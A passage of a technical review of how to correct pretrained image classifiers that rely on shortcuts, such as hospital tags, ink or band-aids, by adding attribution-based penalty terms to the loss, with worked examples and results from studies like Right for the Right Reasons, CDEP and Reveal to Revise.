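# Correcting pretrained models with explanation-based objectives

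## Why a pretrained model may need correction, and what an explanation adds

A pretrained model is a neural network already trained on a large dataset, whose weights are the starting point for a new task or a repair. To correct one with an explanation-based objective, an engineer trains it a little further with an extra term in the loss function, the quantity that training reduces. The extra term comes from an explanation of the model's output, usually a score for how much each part of the input contributed to it, and is large when the explanation differs from what a person has specified. The method suits networks that give right answers for the wrong reasons, such as a skin-lesion classifier that responds to ink on the skin.

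Reusing a pretrained model for a new task is called transfer learning. It is usually done by fine-tuning, which means training the model further, typically for a short time and on less data. For image tasks, the starting point is often a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, even when the new task involves very different images, such as X-rays. An engineer can fine-tune every weight, or freeze most layers (hold their weights fixed) and train only the top ones.

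### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces shortcuts to two origins. Some come from correlations that exist in the world. For example, photographs of waterbirds tend to have water in the background, and a classifier can learn to recognize the water instead of the bird. Others come from how people collected the data, as when a photographer's signature happens to appear only on pictures of one class. Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task, and water would be proper evidence for a classifier of habitats.

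In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so the hospital system alone strongly predicts the diagnosis. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. On new images from the same two systems, the network scored 0.931, while ranking patients by hospital system alone, without using the image, scored 0.861. On images from a third system, in Indiana, the network scored 0.815.

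A second network, trained to identify the hospital from the image, correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH radiographs. Its activation maps highlighted, among other places, a metal token that technicians lay in the corner of the field of view. Covering the token would not have hidden the source, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it with 95% certainty. Hospitals differ in many ways, and Zech and colleagues could not rule out other causes for the drop in Indiana. Their better evidence comes from a controlled comparison. They drew training sets of equal size from the two hospitals and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between them. With equal pneumonia rates, the AUC was 0.739 on images from the two training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 on images from the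 training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

### What a pretrained model passes on

In the X-ray case the fault entered with the fine-tuning data. A fault can also arrive with the pretrained weights, and an engineer who has cleaned the new dataset with care may still inherit it. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, gave this the name bias transfer and began with a linear classifier, where the mechanism is plain. Let the classifier have weights w and predict σ(w·x) for an input x, with σ the logistic function. One step of gradient descent on an example with label y changes w by a multiple of

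(σ(w·x) − y) · x,

which is a multiple of the example itself. Fine-tuning can therefore move w only in directions that the new examples span. If there are fewer examples than input dimensions, some directions lie outside that span, and whatever sensitivity the pretrained weights had along them stays exactly as it was.

To test the idea on deep networks, they deliberately trained a model on flawed data. They added a small yellow square to a fraction of the dog pictures in ImageNet (118 of its classes are dogs), left the labels unchanged, and trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, from scratch on the result. They then fine-tuned this source model on 11 other datasets, each with between 2,040 and 75,750 training images and none containing the square. They measured the share of correctly classified test images that the model got wrong once the square was added. Because a square can cause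 errors in any model, they compared this share with that of a source model trained on clean ImageNet.

The planted sensitivity carried over to the target datasets when only the last layer was trained, and to a lesser degree when all weights were trained. In a further test of full fine-tuning on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, the other architectures tested were less affected than ResNet-18. The number of dog pictures with the square had no clear effect on how much sensitivity remained. They then de-biased the target data by spreading the square evenly over all classes, so that it predicted nothing. Full fine-tuning on this data removed the sensitivity, but training only the last layer did not remove it entirely.

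Because yellow squares are artificial, Salman and colleagues also tested a bias in photographs of faces. They used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, to train a model to tell old faces from young ones. In this source data, 4,000 of the 5,000 old faces were men and 4,000 of the 5,000 young faces were women. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 other portraits, 2,500 for each combination of age and gender. The model remained more sensitive to gender than one whose source data had been balanced, and this time fine-tuning all the weights did not fix the problem. They also found faults that nobody had introduced deliberately. Overlaying a chain-link pattern on CIFAR-10 images pushed the predictions of an ImageNet-pretrained model towards particular classes, even though CIFAR-10 has no class for fences. Models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 were unaffected.

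Bias from pretraining does not always carry over to a new task. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, pretrained one network to classify gender and three others on less gendered attributes, then fine-tuned all layers of each on 1,024 CelebA portraits to recognise 11 further attributes. For four of the 11, starting from the gender-trained network gave a larger gap in false positives between women and men; for the other seven it did not. The difference between starting points also disappeared with more fine-tuning data, at around 512 images for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes. They suspect that Salman and colleagues saw bias survive de-biased data because some layers were frozen. That fits the yellow-square result but not the portrait result, where bias survived full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced images. One reason may be that the portrait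 model had the same task before and after fine-tuning, so its old solution, including the gender cue, was already close to a good one.

Later studies of larger models also disagree about whether fine-tuned models inherit bias from pretrained ones. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) adapted 29 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to answer questions about images and to write captions. They found no consistent pattern across 28 correlations between bias before and after adaptation, and attributed this to the adapted models becoming alike whatever their origin. For language models, *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that earlier studies had not shown significant transfer through fine-tuning. However, *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) found that a weight change that reduced stereotyping in base models worked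 as well on their instruction-tuned versions, and infers that ordinary fine-tuning had left the biased features in place. The fairness survey *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) treats inheritance as the general tendency, which is a somewhat stronger claim than the experiments support. Inheritance is common enough to test for, and it is most likely when there is little fine-tuning data or most layers are frozen.

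### Why labels may not repair the fault

Fine-tuning on balanced data works, when it works, because the examples contradict the shortcut. Often no such examples are at hand. Suppose a model has two inputs, a true feature a and a shortcut s, each equal to +1 or −1, and computes the score w₁a + w₂s. In the fine-tuning data a, s and the label always agree. The squared error on every example is then

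(w₁ + w₂ − 1)².

The training loss is zero at the intended solution, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, and also at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, where the model uses only the shortcut. A pretrained model that starts at the shortcut solution has no error to reduce, so further training won't change it, however many examples the engineer adds in which the intended feature a and the shortcut s agree. The model will be wrong whenever a and s disagree.

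Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, showed the same ambiguity in a small neural network trained from scratch. They used two classes of five-by-five-pixel images. In one class, the four corners shared a colour and the three top-middle pixels all had different colours; in the other, neither held. Either rule alone classifies every image correctly, but the network learned the corner rule at every restart. When they kept the same labels and added a penalty on sensitivity to the corners, the network learned the other rule. Annotating 50 images (0.2% of the data) was enough, as long as every training batch included some of them.

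In real data the agreement is rarely perfect, and the exceptions carry information, but they may have too little influence on training. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists several reasons why training still tends towards the shortcut: it is often simpler to learn, it may be less noisy than the true feature, and a network with many parameters can memorise the few exceptions.

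### What the explanation term adds

An attribution is a score for how much each part of the input contributed to an output. For an image, the scores form a map of the same shape as the picture. The simplest kind is the input gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if a given pixel changed slightly. In the two-feature model, the gradient with respect to s is w₂. The intended and shortcut solutions fit the labels equally well, but the attribution to s is 0 for the intended solution and 1 for the shortcut. Adding λw₂² to the error makes the intended solution the only minimum for any positive λ. It also gives the objective a nonzero slope at the shortcut, so training can move a model that starts there.

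Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, write the general form, which most of the methods in this field share:

L = L_task + λ · L_explanation

L_task is the ordinary loss on the labels. L_explanation measures the distance between the model's explanation and a target explanation. The model's explanation must be differentiable with respect to the weights, because gradient descent depends on how a change in each weight would alter the explanation. A heat map from a procedure without usable derivatives can inform a person, but it can't be used to train the model this way. A person has to supply the target, either directly or by writing a rule, often as a mask that marks the parts of the input the model should use or ignore. In the skin-cancer images that Rieger and colleagues used, about half the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones had a coloured patch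 beside them. Their mask covered the patches, and the target attribution there was zero.

The explanation weight λ sets how much the second term counts. In the toy model its size doesn't matter, because the true feature alone is enough to predict the labels. Where the true feature is weaker than the shortcut, a larger λ reduces reliance on the shortcut but increases errors on the training data. Ross and colleagues chose λ so that the two terms had similar magnitudes, which in most of their experiments meant 1,000. That figure depends on the units of the explanation and has no meaning outside their set-up.

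This approach assumes that the explanation is faithful, so that a low score on the patch means the patch has little effect on the output. It also assumes that the target is right. Rieger and colleagues point out that a wrong or biased target produces a wrong and biased model, much as wrong labels do.

### Diagnosis, training and repair

Researchers use explanations for three purposes that are easy to confuse. One is diagnosis, which leaves the model unchanged. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) examined a melanoma classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe, using 130 lesions photographed with and without violet surgical ink. The ink reduced the classifier's specificity, the share of benign lesions it correctly cleared, from 84.1% to 45.8%. Cropping the ink out of the pictures raised it to 97.2%. Gradient heat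 maps linked the false alarms to the ink. The study recommended keeping ink out of the pictures and did not retrain the network.

A second use is to train a network with the explanation term from the beginning, so that it never learns the shortcut. Ross and colleagues used the term this way throughout. In one test, they used handwritten digits with a grey square in a corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training set but was random in the test set. Without the explanation term, test accuracy was 55%, compared with 96% for the same network on plain digits.

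This report is about repair, which starts from a network that already has the fault. The skin-cancer experiment of Rieger and colleagues tests prevention in a pretrained model. Their network was pretrained on ImageNet, but the coloured patches appeared only in the fine-tuning data, when the penalty was already on. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) tested repair in *Reveal to Revise*. They trained image classifiers on skin lesions, found which artefacts the finished models had learned to use, and then fine-tuned only the last dense layers for 10 epochs (passes through the data), in some versions with an explanation term.

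Such a short run is appealing partly because it saves computation, though small networks need little to begin with. Salman and colleagues could train an ImageNet model in about an hour on a single graphics processor. Data is a bigger obstacle to retraining. The original training set may be proprietary, as with Google's JFT-300, and retraining on the same data with the same loss would risk teaching the model the same shortcut again. Training from scratch on the small target dataset avoids an inherited fault, but Wang and Russakovsky found that such models, although fairer, performed worse than pretrained ones until they were trained on the full set of roughly 130,000 portraits. Correcting a pretrained model keeps the benefits of pretraining and can take very little training. The unlearning method in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, which does not use attributions,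 needs a few hundred training steps.

Briefly fine-tuning a few layers can also be too weak to correct a model. Pahde and colleagues stamped a piece of text on some training images of one class and later on every test image. One of their networks, a VGG-16, was 86.9% accurate on the original test images but only 19.1% accurate on the stamped ones. The best of four corrections raised its accuracy on the stamped images to only 32.4%. Pahde and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning the last layer was not enough for that network to learn another way of solving the task.

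## Finding the fault and stating what the explanation should be

Before an engineer can penalise a model for using band-aids, someone has to discover that it does and mark where the band-aids are in the images. Pahde and colleagues arranged this work as a cycle of finding odd behaviour, labelling the images that show it, locating the artefact in each image, correcting the model, and testing it again.

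They ran the cycle on pretrained networks that had been fine-tuned on one of two medical datasets. ISIC 2019 has 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight classes. Pediatric Bone Age has 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, which they sorted into five age groups.

### The reveal-and-revise cycle

The search starts with an attribution map for every image. Pahde and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to each unit's contribution. The pixels' shares add up to the original score. Reading the maps one at a time is slow and can mislead. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that a sensible map for one image proves little, because that image may not contain the artefact.

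Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) therefore compares maps across the dataset. One common measure of the similarity of two maps hᵢ and hⱼ is

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how close two maps must be to count as alike. The method links each map to its nearest neighbours, with these similarities as the strengths of the links. A few eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian matrix then give every image a short list of coordinates, in which strongly linked maps lie close together, and an ordinary clustering algorithm groups them. Delzer and Bender show the result for handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red. The images fell into two clusters, one where the network relied on the colour and one where it relied on the shape. A person still has to look at each cluster and decide whether the strategy is legitimate.

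Pahde and colleagues also used concept relevance propagation (CRP), which restricts the backward pass to chosen channels of a hidden layer. The practitioner looks at the images in which a channel contributed most, with the irrelevant parts darkened. In the bone-age data, this revealed a shortcut they had not planted. Radiologists lay a lead "L" beside the hand to mark which side of the body it belongs to. The X-rays are scaled to make all hands a similar size, so the "L" looks larger beside a young child's hand, and the networks used its size to estimate age. Clustering produced no group that matched this fault, perhaps because the marker's size varies gradually instead of dividing the images into two groups.

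The method takes the images in a suspicious cluster, or the top images for a suspicious channel, as examples of the artefact. It uses them to compute a concept direction, a vector in a layer's activation space that separates images with the artefact from images without it. It then multiplies the layer's activations by this vector, element by element, and propagates the result back to the pixels to produce a heat map of the artefact, which it converts into a mask. A person has to inspect the clusters and channels but doesn't have to outline the artefact on every image.

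The masks serve as the target for a penalty on input attributions, and the direction is used for corrections inside the network. Pahde and colleagues tested the corrections by measuring the share of attribution that falls on the artefact, and the accuracy on test images with artefacts cropped from other images and pasted in. For band-aids, fine-tuning a VGG-16 network with a gradient penalty rather than without one lowered the attribution share from 45.5% to 14.3%. Accuracy rose from 71.5% to 74.4% on images with a pasted band-aid but fell from 80.1% to 78.0% on the original test set. For the "L" markers, the share fell from 29.6% to 9.6% and accuracy on the altered images rose from 62.2% to 65.7%, with almost no change on the originals.

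They then ran the cycle three times on the skin-lesion VGG-16, correcting it for skin markers, band-aids and rulers in turn and keeping the earlier penalties so that the network would not relearn an old shortcut. The share of attribution on the artefacts fell from 18.4% to 14.6% for skin markers, from 45.5% to 15.7% for band-aids and from 24.2% to 8.5% for rulers. Accuracy on images with the pasted artefacts rose by 0.6, 3.0 and 3.1 percentage points respectively. No new shortcut emerged, although they warn that one might if a larger part of the network were retrained.

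The gains in accuracy are much smaller than the changes in attribution. This may be partly because a pasted band-aid can hide the lesion, which would lower even a perfect model's accuracy. The design also has a weakness, because the same localisation method supplies the training target, the region for measuring attribution and the cut-outs for the altered test set. If the method regularly missed part of an artefact, all three would share the error and the test would not reveal it.

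### What each form of target can express

A mask is one way to state what an explanation should be. The main ways differ in what the annotator must provide and in which faults the annotator can describe.

| Target | What a person supplies | Faults it can express | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel mask | An outline on each image, or one outline if the artefact never moves | Stamps, rulers, coloured patches | Anything that occupies the same pixels as the real evidence |
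| Bounding box | A rectangle on each image | Artefacts that stand clear of the object | As for masks, and artefacts that touch the object |
| Word list | One list for the whole dataset | Particular words and names | Word order, length, style |
| Per-image concept label | A yes or no for each image in a sample | Colour casts, lighting, size, and local artefacts too | Concepts that nobody has named, or that the network does not encode along a clear direction |

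Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, class masks and boxes as expensive and image-level labels as slightly less so, but give no figures. The expense also depends on how many images need annotation. Ross and colleagues needed to annotate only 50 in their toy problem, and some penalties work with coarse boxes. A box takes less work to draw than an outline but is less exact. For example, if a band-aid touches a mole, a box around the band-aid also marks some of the mole as forbidden.

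No amount of drawing will make a mask express a change in brightness. Suppose that the fault adds the same small amount c to every pixel of an image x. To first order, the output f changes by

c · Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ.

A mask for sensitivity to overall brightness has to cover the whole picture, so the penalty pushes every gradient towards zero, including those on the lesion. But a model can be insensitive to overall brightness and still have large gradients at individual pixels, because positive and negative gradients can sum to zero. This happens in a model that responds to the contrast between a lesion and the skin around it. The target should therefore be that the output stays the same when every pixel brightens by the same amount, even if it responds to changes in individual pixels.

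Per-image labels make it possible to learn such directions from examples. Two of the datasets that Delzer and Bender used contain faults of this kind. In one, tissue images from two hospitals differ in colour (pink or purple), and the colour correlates with the diagnosis. The other has 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles. The task is to distinguish early follicles from growing ones by the layers of cells around them, but 776 of the 931 early follicles are small and 459 of the 576 growing ones are large. A mask can't separate a follicle's size from its cell layers because both occupy the same pixels, but a label that records each follicle as "large" or "small" can.

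Besides drawing time, these labels require the annotator to choose a cut-off for features that vary continuously, such as size and colour. The sample must also include images of the same class with and without the feature, or the direction will pick up the class itself. The stronger the shortcut, the rarer such images become. In most of the datasets that Delzer and Bender built, the rarest combination of class and feature had 8 of the 800 training images and 2 of the 200 validation images. They trained their networks from random weights on the flawed data and then corrected the networks, so their results concern repair but not what a model has learned in pretraining.

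For text, a word list is the easiest target to write by hand because it covers every occurrence of a word at once. It works less well when the shortcut is a pattern rather than a word. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model to read batches of training texts, without their labels, and propose surface patterns that recur but are not logically needed for the task. These include structural and relational patterns as well as lexical ones. Each comes with a short expression that a computer can evaluate as true or false for any text. Roughly like a concept label for an image, the expression identifies the affected texts but not necessarily the words whose attribution should be zero.

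### Targets that need little human work

Marking what the model should use, instead of what it should ignore, has an advantage: the annotator only needs to understand the task, and an existing model may be able to do the marking. Petryk and colleagues did this with CLIP. For a dataset of birds they wrote two prompts, "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird", and computed which parts of each training image raised CLIP's match with the prompts. They used Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a late layer by their gradients and adds them up. The resulting map A has 7 × 7 cells, which they enlarged to the size of the image and scaled to run from 0 to 1. Their explanation term is

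λ · Σᵢ |∂y/∂xᵢ| · (1 − Aᵢ),

so a pixel with no connection to the prompt carries the full penalty and a pixel on the bird carries little.

Petryk and colleagues used Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water and land backgrounds. They applied the explanation term while a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet learned the new task, so the experiment tests whether the term prevents a fault. When 95% of the training birds had their usual background, the term improved worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background) by 2.88 points over the best alternative. When all of them did, the gain was 15.15 points. In the second case, the labels fit the bird and the background equally well, and the prompt determined which one the network learned. With the same training images but prompts such as "a photo of a landscape", worst-group accuracy at classifying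 backgrounds was 7.32 points higher than the 72.90% of a network trained without the term.

This approach assumes that CLIP can find the thing named in the prompt, but Petryk and colleagues show cases where it did not and the classifier still relied on distractors. The approach also assumes that the evidence and the shortcut lie in different pixels. Their counterexample is a classifier that estimates a person's age and relies on race, since both are visible in the same face. Each cell in the 7 × 7 grid covers 32 × 32 pixels, so the penalty would probably also miss a small stamp at the edge of the object. Any biases in CLIP would enter the target too.

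Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, obtained target explanations without any annotation. They trained a network on clean images and stored its Grad-CAM maps as targets. They then trained a second network on degraded copies of the same images, with a loss term for the squared difference between its maps and the stored ones. By "bias" they mean the systematic error in the degraded images, such as blur, a shifted colour temperature or a change from day to night. In a test on blurred pictures from wearable cameras, ordinary fine-tuning on blurred images improved agreement with the clean maps by less than 44%. Adding the explanation term improved it by up to 229%, and predictions also became more accurate.

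These targets work for whole-image changes that a mask cannot handle, because the clean map shows where the evidence was before the change. However, every degraded image needs a clean counterpart, which in practice limits the method to faults that the engineer can simulate. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the clean network's maps are correct. If that network recognises waterbirds by the water, the second network will learn to do the same from the copied target.

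### Faults that nobody has noticed

Every target so far, except the maps that mark what to use, describes a fault that someone already suspects. Critics can fairly object that the worst shortcuts are the ones nobody has thought of, and that explanations may not reveal them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal such shortcuts in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Some networks learned to associate one class with a planted signal: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other images switched its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if none of the signals did so more than 10% of the time.

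When the signal was a tag and the test images contained it, the attribution maps highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, and Adebayo and colleagues consider values above 0.75 high. When the signal was the blurred background, no attribution method was reliable. The maps of normal networks also highlighted the tag, so an engineer who trusted them would write a penalty for a fault that the model does not have. Their similarity to the same ideal map was 0.46 to 0.61 on the hand X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 on the dogs.

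To simulate a user who does not suspect the tag, they compared the maps of faulty and normal networks on images without it. On the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for a fourth, guided backpropagation. They conclude that the maps give no warning. But by their own rule of thumb, values below 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the maps did differ for three of the methods. This difference is of little use to an engineer who has no normal network to compare with the faulty one.

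Their study of 200 people is therefore the stronger evidence. Participants saw the output of a dog-breed classifier and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for deployment. Without explanations, the median rating of the faulty classifier was 4. Participants who saw explanations but had no warning about possible shortcuts gave it a median of 3, more doubtful but not a rejection. Among those with a warning, only users of TCAV rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly an output responds to a concept the user has chosen, so it can only check for a shortcut the user already suspects.

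*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS): Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations* (2022), a reply published the same year, proposes a way to score how well any type of explanation reveals a shortcut that is unknown in advance. The two positions are less opposed than their titles suggest, because an explanation may contain enough information to expose a fault that people still fail to notice. Researchers did discover the "L" marker, but they were looking for shortcuts and inspected the network's internal channels. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, the participants who received no warning had neither advantage.

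Automated searches aim to find faults that people would otherwise notice only by luck. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy struggled with complex features and with severe imbalance between groups, the conditions in which help is most needed. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) looks for features shared by images that belong to different classes but that the model puts in the same class. A shortcut that agrees with the label on every available image causes no such confusions, so the search needs some images on which the shortcut fails. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports a test with five planted correlations, four of which the models had learned. The search clearly named three of those four, described the other, wind, only as a continuous sound, and raised no false alarms. This result is encouraging, but planted sounds are probably easier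 to recognise than faults that arise by accident.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, claim to be the first to discover shortcuts without domain knowledge. They study vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. They train an auxiliary model, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce part of the transformer's computation using a small number of active features at a time, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The auxiliary model's weights show how strongly one feature feeds another. For a given class, the method finds the feature that most influences the output and examines every feature that feeds it. It flags one of these as a shortcut if its connection is strong but it is rarely active in images of the class. In a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, this rule flagged graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds,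 both of which earlier researchers had found by inspection.

Chen and colleagues show results for only those two classes. Their rule works if the shortcut is rare in the reference images, which came from ImageNet and two other collections. But the method labels a feature causal if it has a strong connection and is often active, so it could wrongly label a background that appears in most photographs of the class, such as water behind waterbirds. A person must also still interpret each flagged feature.

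Chen and colleagues also did not turn the discoveries into a training target. In a separate experiment on Waterbirds, they replaced selected features with their average values while a CLIP-based classifier was running, without changing the weights. This raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 48% to 71% and lowered it for landbirds on land from 98% to 95%. They selected the features by comparing training images with water backgrounds to those with land backgrounds, so they already knew what the shortcut was.

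Two kinds of target can be used without naming a fault. The first is a person's judgement of altered images. In the counterfactual knowledge distillation described by Delzer and Bender, a generator changes an image just enough to flip the model's prediction, and a person says whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the altered image is added to the training data with its original label. The person needs to know the task but not the shortcut, and the model is corrected by training on new examples, without a penalty on its explanations. The second kind of target marks what the model should use, as Petryk and colleagues did. The model is then penalised for using anything outside the object, including shortcuts nobody has noticed, but not for using shortcuts on the object itself. In the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, most regions of the image were enough to identify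 the hospital, so a mask that confined the model to the lungs would probably still let it learn where the patient was treated.

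## Penalties on input attributions

Using a mask as a training signal requires a differentiable score for how much the model relies on the marked pixels. Researchers have tried several scores, which differ in how much compute they need. Some can fall almost to zero while the model still relies on the shortcut.

### The masked input gradient

Ross and colleagues use the input gradient as their score. Let mᵢ be 1 for every input dimension the model should ignore and 0 for the rest, and let ŷₖ be the predicted probability of class k. For a training example whose correct class is c, their loss is

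−log ŷ_c + λ · Σᵢ (mᵢ · ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log ŷₖ)²,

plus a small penalty on the squared weights. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The second is zero if slightly changing a marked pixel has no effect on the summed log probabilities. Ross and colleagues penalise gradients in the forbidden region instead of rewarding them in the permitted one, because nobody knows in advance how large the permitted gradients should be. Far from the decision boundary, even a relevant pixel should have a small gradient.

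The logarithms matter when the model has already finished training. With two classes, where p = σ(w·x) is the probability of one of them, the input gradient of p is p(1 − p)w, which is only about 0.01w when p is 0.99. The gradient of log p + log(1 − p) is (1 − 2p)w, or −0.98w at the same point. A trained model is confident about most of its training examples, so a penalty on the gradient of the plain probability would barely affect it. Ross and colleagues chose log probabilities for the more practical reason that they worked best in their experiments. They summed over the classes because this gave slightly more stable results than using the predicted class alone.

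Choosing λ by accuracy on held-out data can favor a model that uses the shortcut if that data contains it too, so Ross and colleagues match the magnitudes of the two loss terms instead. In their tests, a λ that was off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger one left the model no better than random guessing. Matching magnitudes is harder when correcting a pretrained model, because its task loss may already be close to zero.

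In tests on small networks trained from scratch, the penalty brought accuracy on the digits with grey squares back to the level reached on plain digits. Another test combined measurements of flowers with measurements from breast-cancer patients, so that either set predicted the label. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when the flower measurements were removed from the test data. A network trained with a penalty on the flower measurements was almost equally accurate with and without them.

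Another version of the method needs no mask. It trains a network, marks the inputs with the largest gradients as forbidden, trains another network, and repeats. A person then chooses among the resulting models. On the digits, one round was enough to recover normal accuracy, although some later networks began to use the squares again.

### A repair with two weights

A linear model with one true feature, x₁, and one shortcut, x₂, also shows step by step how the penalty changes pretrained weights. The model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its pretrained weights are (1, 3). In the fine-tuning data, x₁ = x₂ = 1 and the target is 4, so the task loss, ½(w₁ + w₂ − 4)², is already zero.

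The penalty is again w₂² (with λ = 1), and its slope with respect to w₂ is 2w₂, or 6 at the start. With a step size of 0.1, the first step lowers w₂ from 3 to 2.4 and leaves w₁ unchanged. The output on the training input is now 3.4, which is too low, so in the next step the task loss raises both weights by 0.06, while the penalty lowers w₂ by 0.48. The weights become (1.06, 1.98).

| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Output on (1, 1) | Output on (1, −1) |
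|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 | 3.4 | −1.4 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 1.98 | 3.04 | −0.92 |
| 5 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 2.69 | 0.10 |
| 60 | 3.90 | 0.04 | 3.94 | 3.86 |
| Limit | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The last column shows the shifted test, in which the shortcut has changed sign and the right answer is still 4. The penalty only removes the shortcut, while the task loss rebuilds the prediction from the true feature more slowly. The error on the training input is largest at step 5, so stopping there would leave a model that is worse on the original data and still wrong on the shifted data.

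### Why the gradient penalty is expensive

Ordinary training differentiates the loss with respect to the weights. A gradient penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the input, so training has to differentiate a second time. In the two-weight model,

∂/∂w₂ (∂f/∂x₂)² = 2 · (∂f/∂x₂) · (∂²f/∂w₂∂x₂) = 2 · w₂ · 1.

For a deep network, the software runs a forward pass to get the output, then a backward pass to get the gradient with respect to the pixels, and keeps a record of both. It then differentiates through that record to find how each weight affects the gradient. On the digits with grey squares, Rieger and colleagues found that adding a penalty raised the time per epoch from 4.7 to 11.2 seconds and peak memory from 0.027 to 0.046 gigabytes. On large networks, the extra memory forces engineers to use smaller batches.

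Freezing layers saves less computation with an input-attribution penalty than in ordinary fine-tuning. If only the top layers are trainable, ordinary fine-tuning can stop its backward pass at the frozen layers, and can even compute their activations once and store them. But the gradient at a pixel depends on both the trainable and the frozen weights, so each time the top layers change, the backward pass has to run through the frozen layers again to reach the pixels.

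### Contextual decomposition

Rieger and colleagues avoid the second differentiation with contextual decomposition, an attribution method that works during the forward pass. It takes a group S of input features, such as the pixels of a coloured patch, and splits the output before the final softmax into two parts:

g(x) = β(x) + γ(x).

β is the contribution of the group and γ is everything else. The calculation begins by separating the group's pixels from the rest of the image and carries both parts through the network layer by layer. A matrix multiplication acts on each part separately, but a nonlinear layer needs a rule for dividing what the two parts produce together. Because β is an ordinary output of the forward pass, one normal backward pass is enough to train on it. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), adds the term

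λ · Σ_S |β(x_S) − t_S|

to the task loss, where t_S is the target for group S and is usually zero.

Because CDEP scores groups of pixels, it can penalise single pixels without penalising combinations of them. Rieger and colleagues tested this on coloured digits, using a network trained from scratch. Each digit had its own colour in training, and the colours were inverted in the test. A single pixel carries colour but not shape, so they penalised the contributions of randomly sampled single pixels. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, whereas penalising input gradients left it at 0.2%. The result shows that CDEP can penalise a misleading feature that occupies the same pixels as the real evidence, but 31% is still poor for such an easy task.

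In their skin-lesion experiment, they started from a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet, froze the early layers and trained only the fully connected layers. They found the coloured patches automatically by dividing each image into segments and picking out those whose colour differed strongly from "typical caucasian skin tone". This rule would probably need changing for darker skin. The results below are averages over three runs. F1 combines the share of cancers found with the share of cancer predictions that were right.

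| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, patch images left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

Leaving the images with patches out of the training set achieved much of the improvement without an explanation penalty. CDEP improved on that by 0.01 in AUC and 0.02 in F1. The penalty also did not stop the networks from using rulers as a shortcut, because the rulers were outside the mask. By a rough count, rulers appeared in 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones, and the networks learned to use them with or without CDEP.

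The poor result for the input-gradient penalty is weaker evidence against the method than it looks. Rieger and colleagues only had enough memory for batches of 16 images, training failed at a higher learning rate, and they could not search widely for better settings. Pahde and colleagues later had some success with a gradient penalty on a similar network.

### Expected gradients

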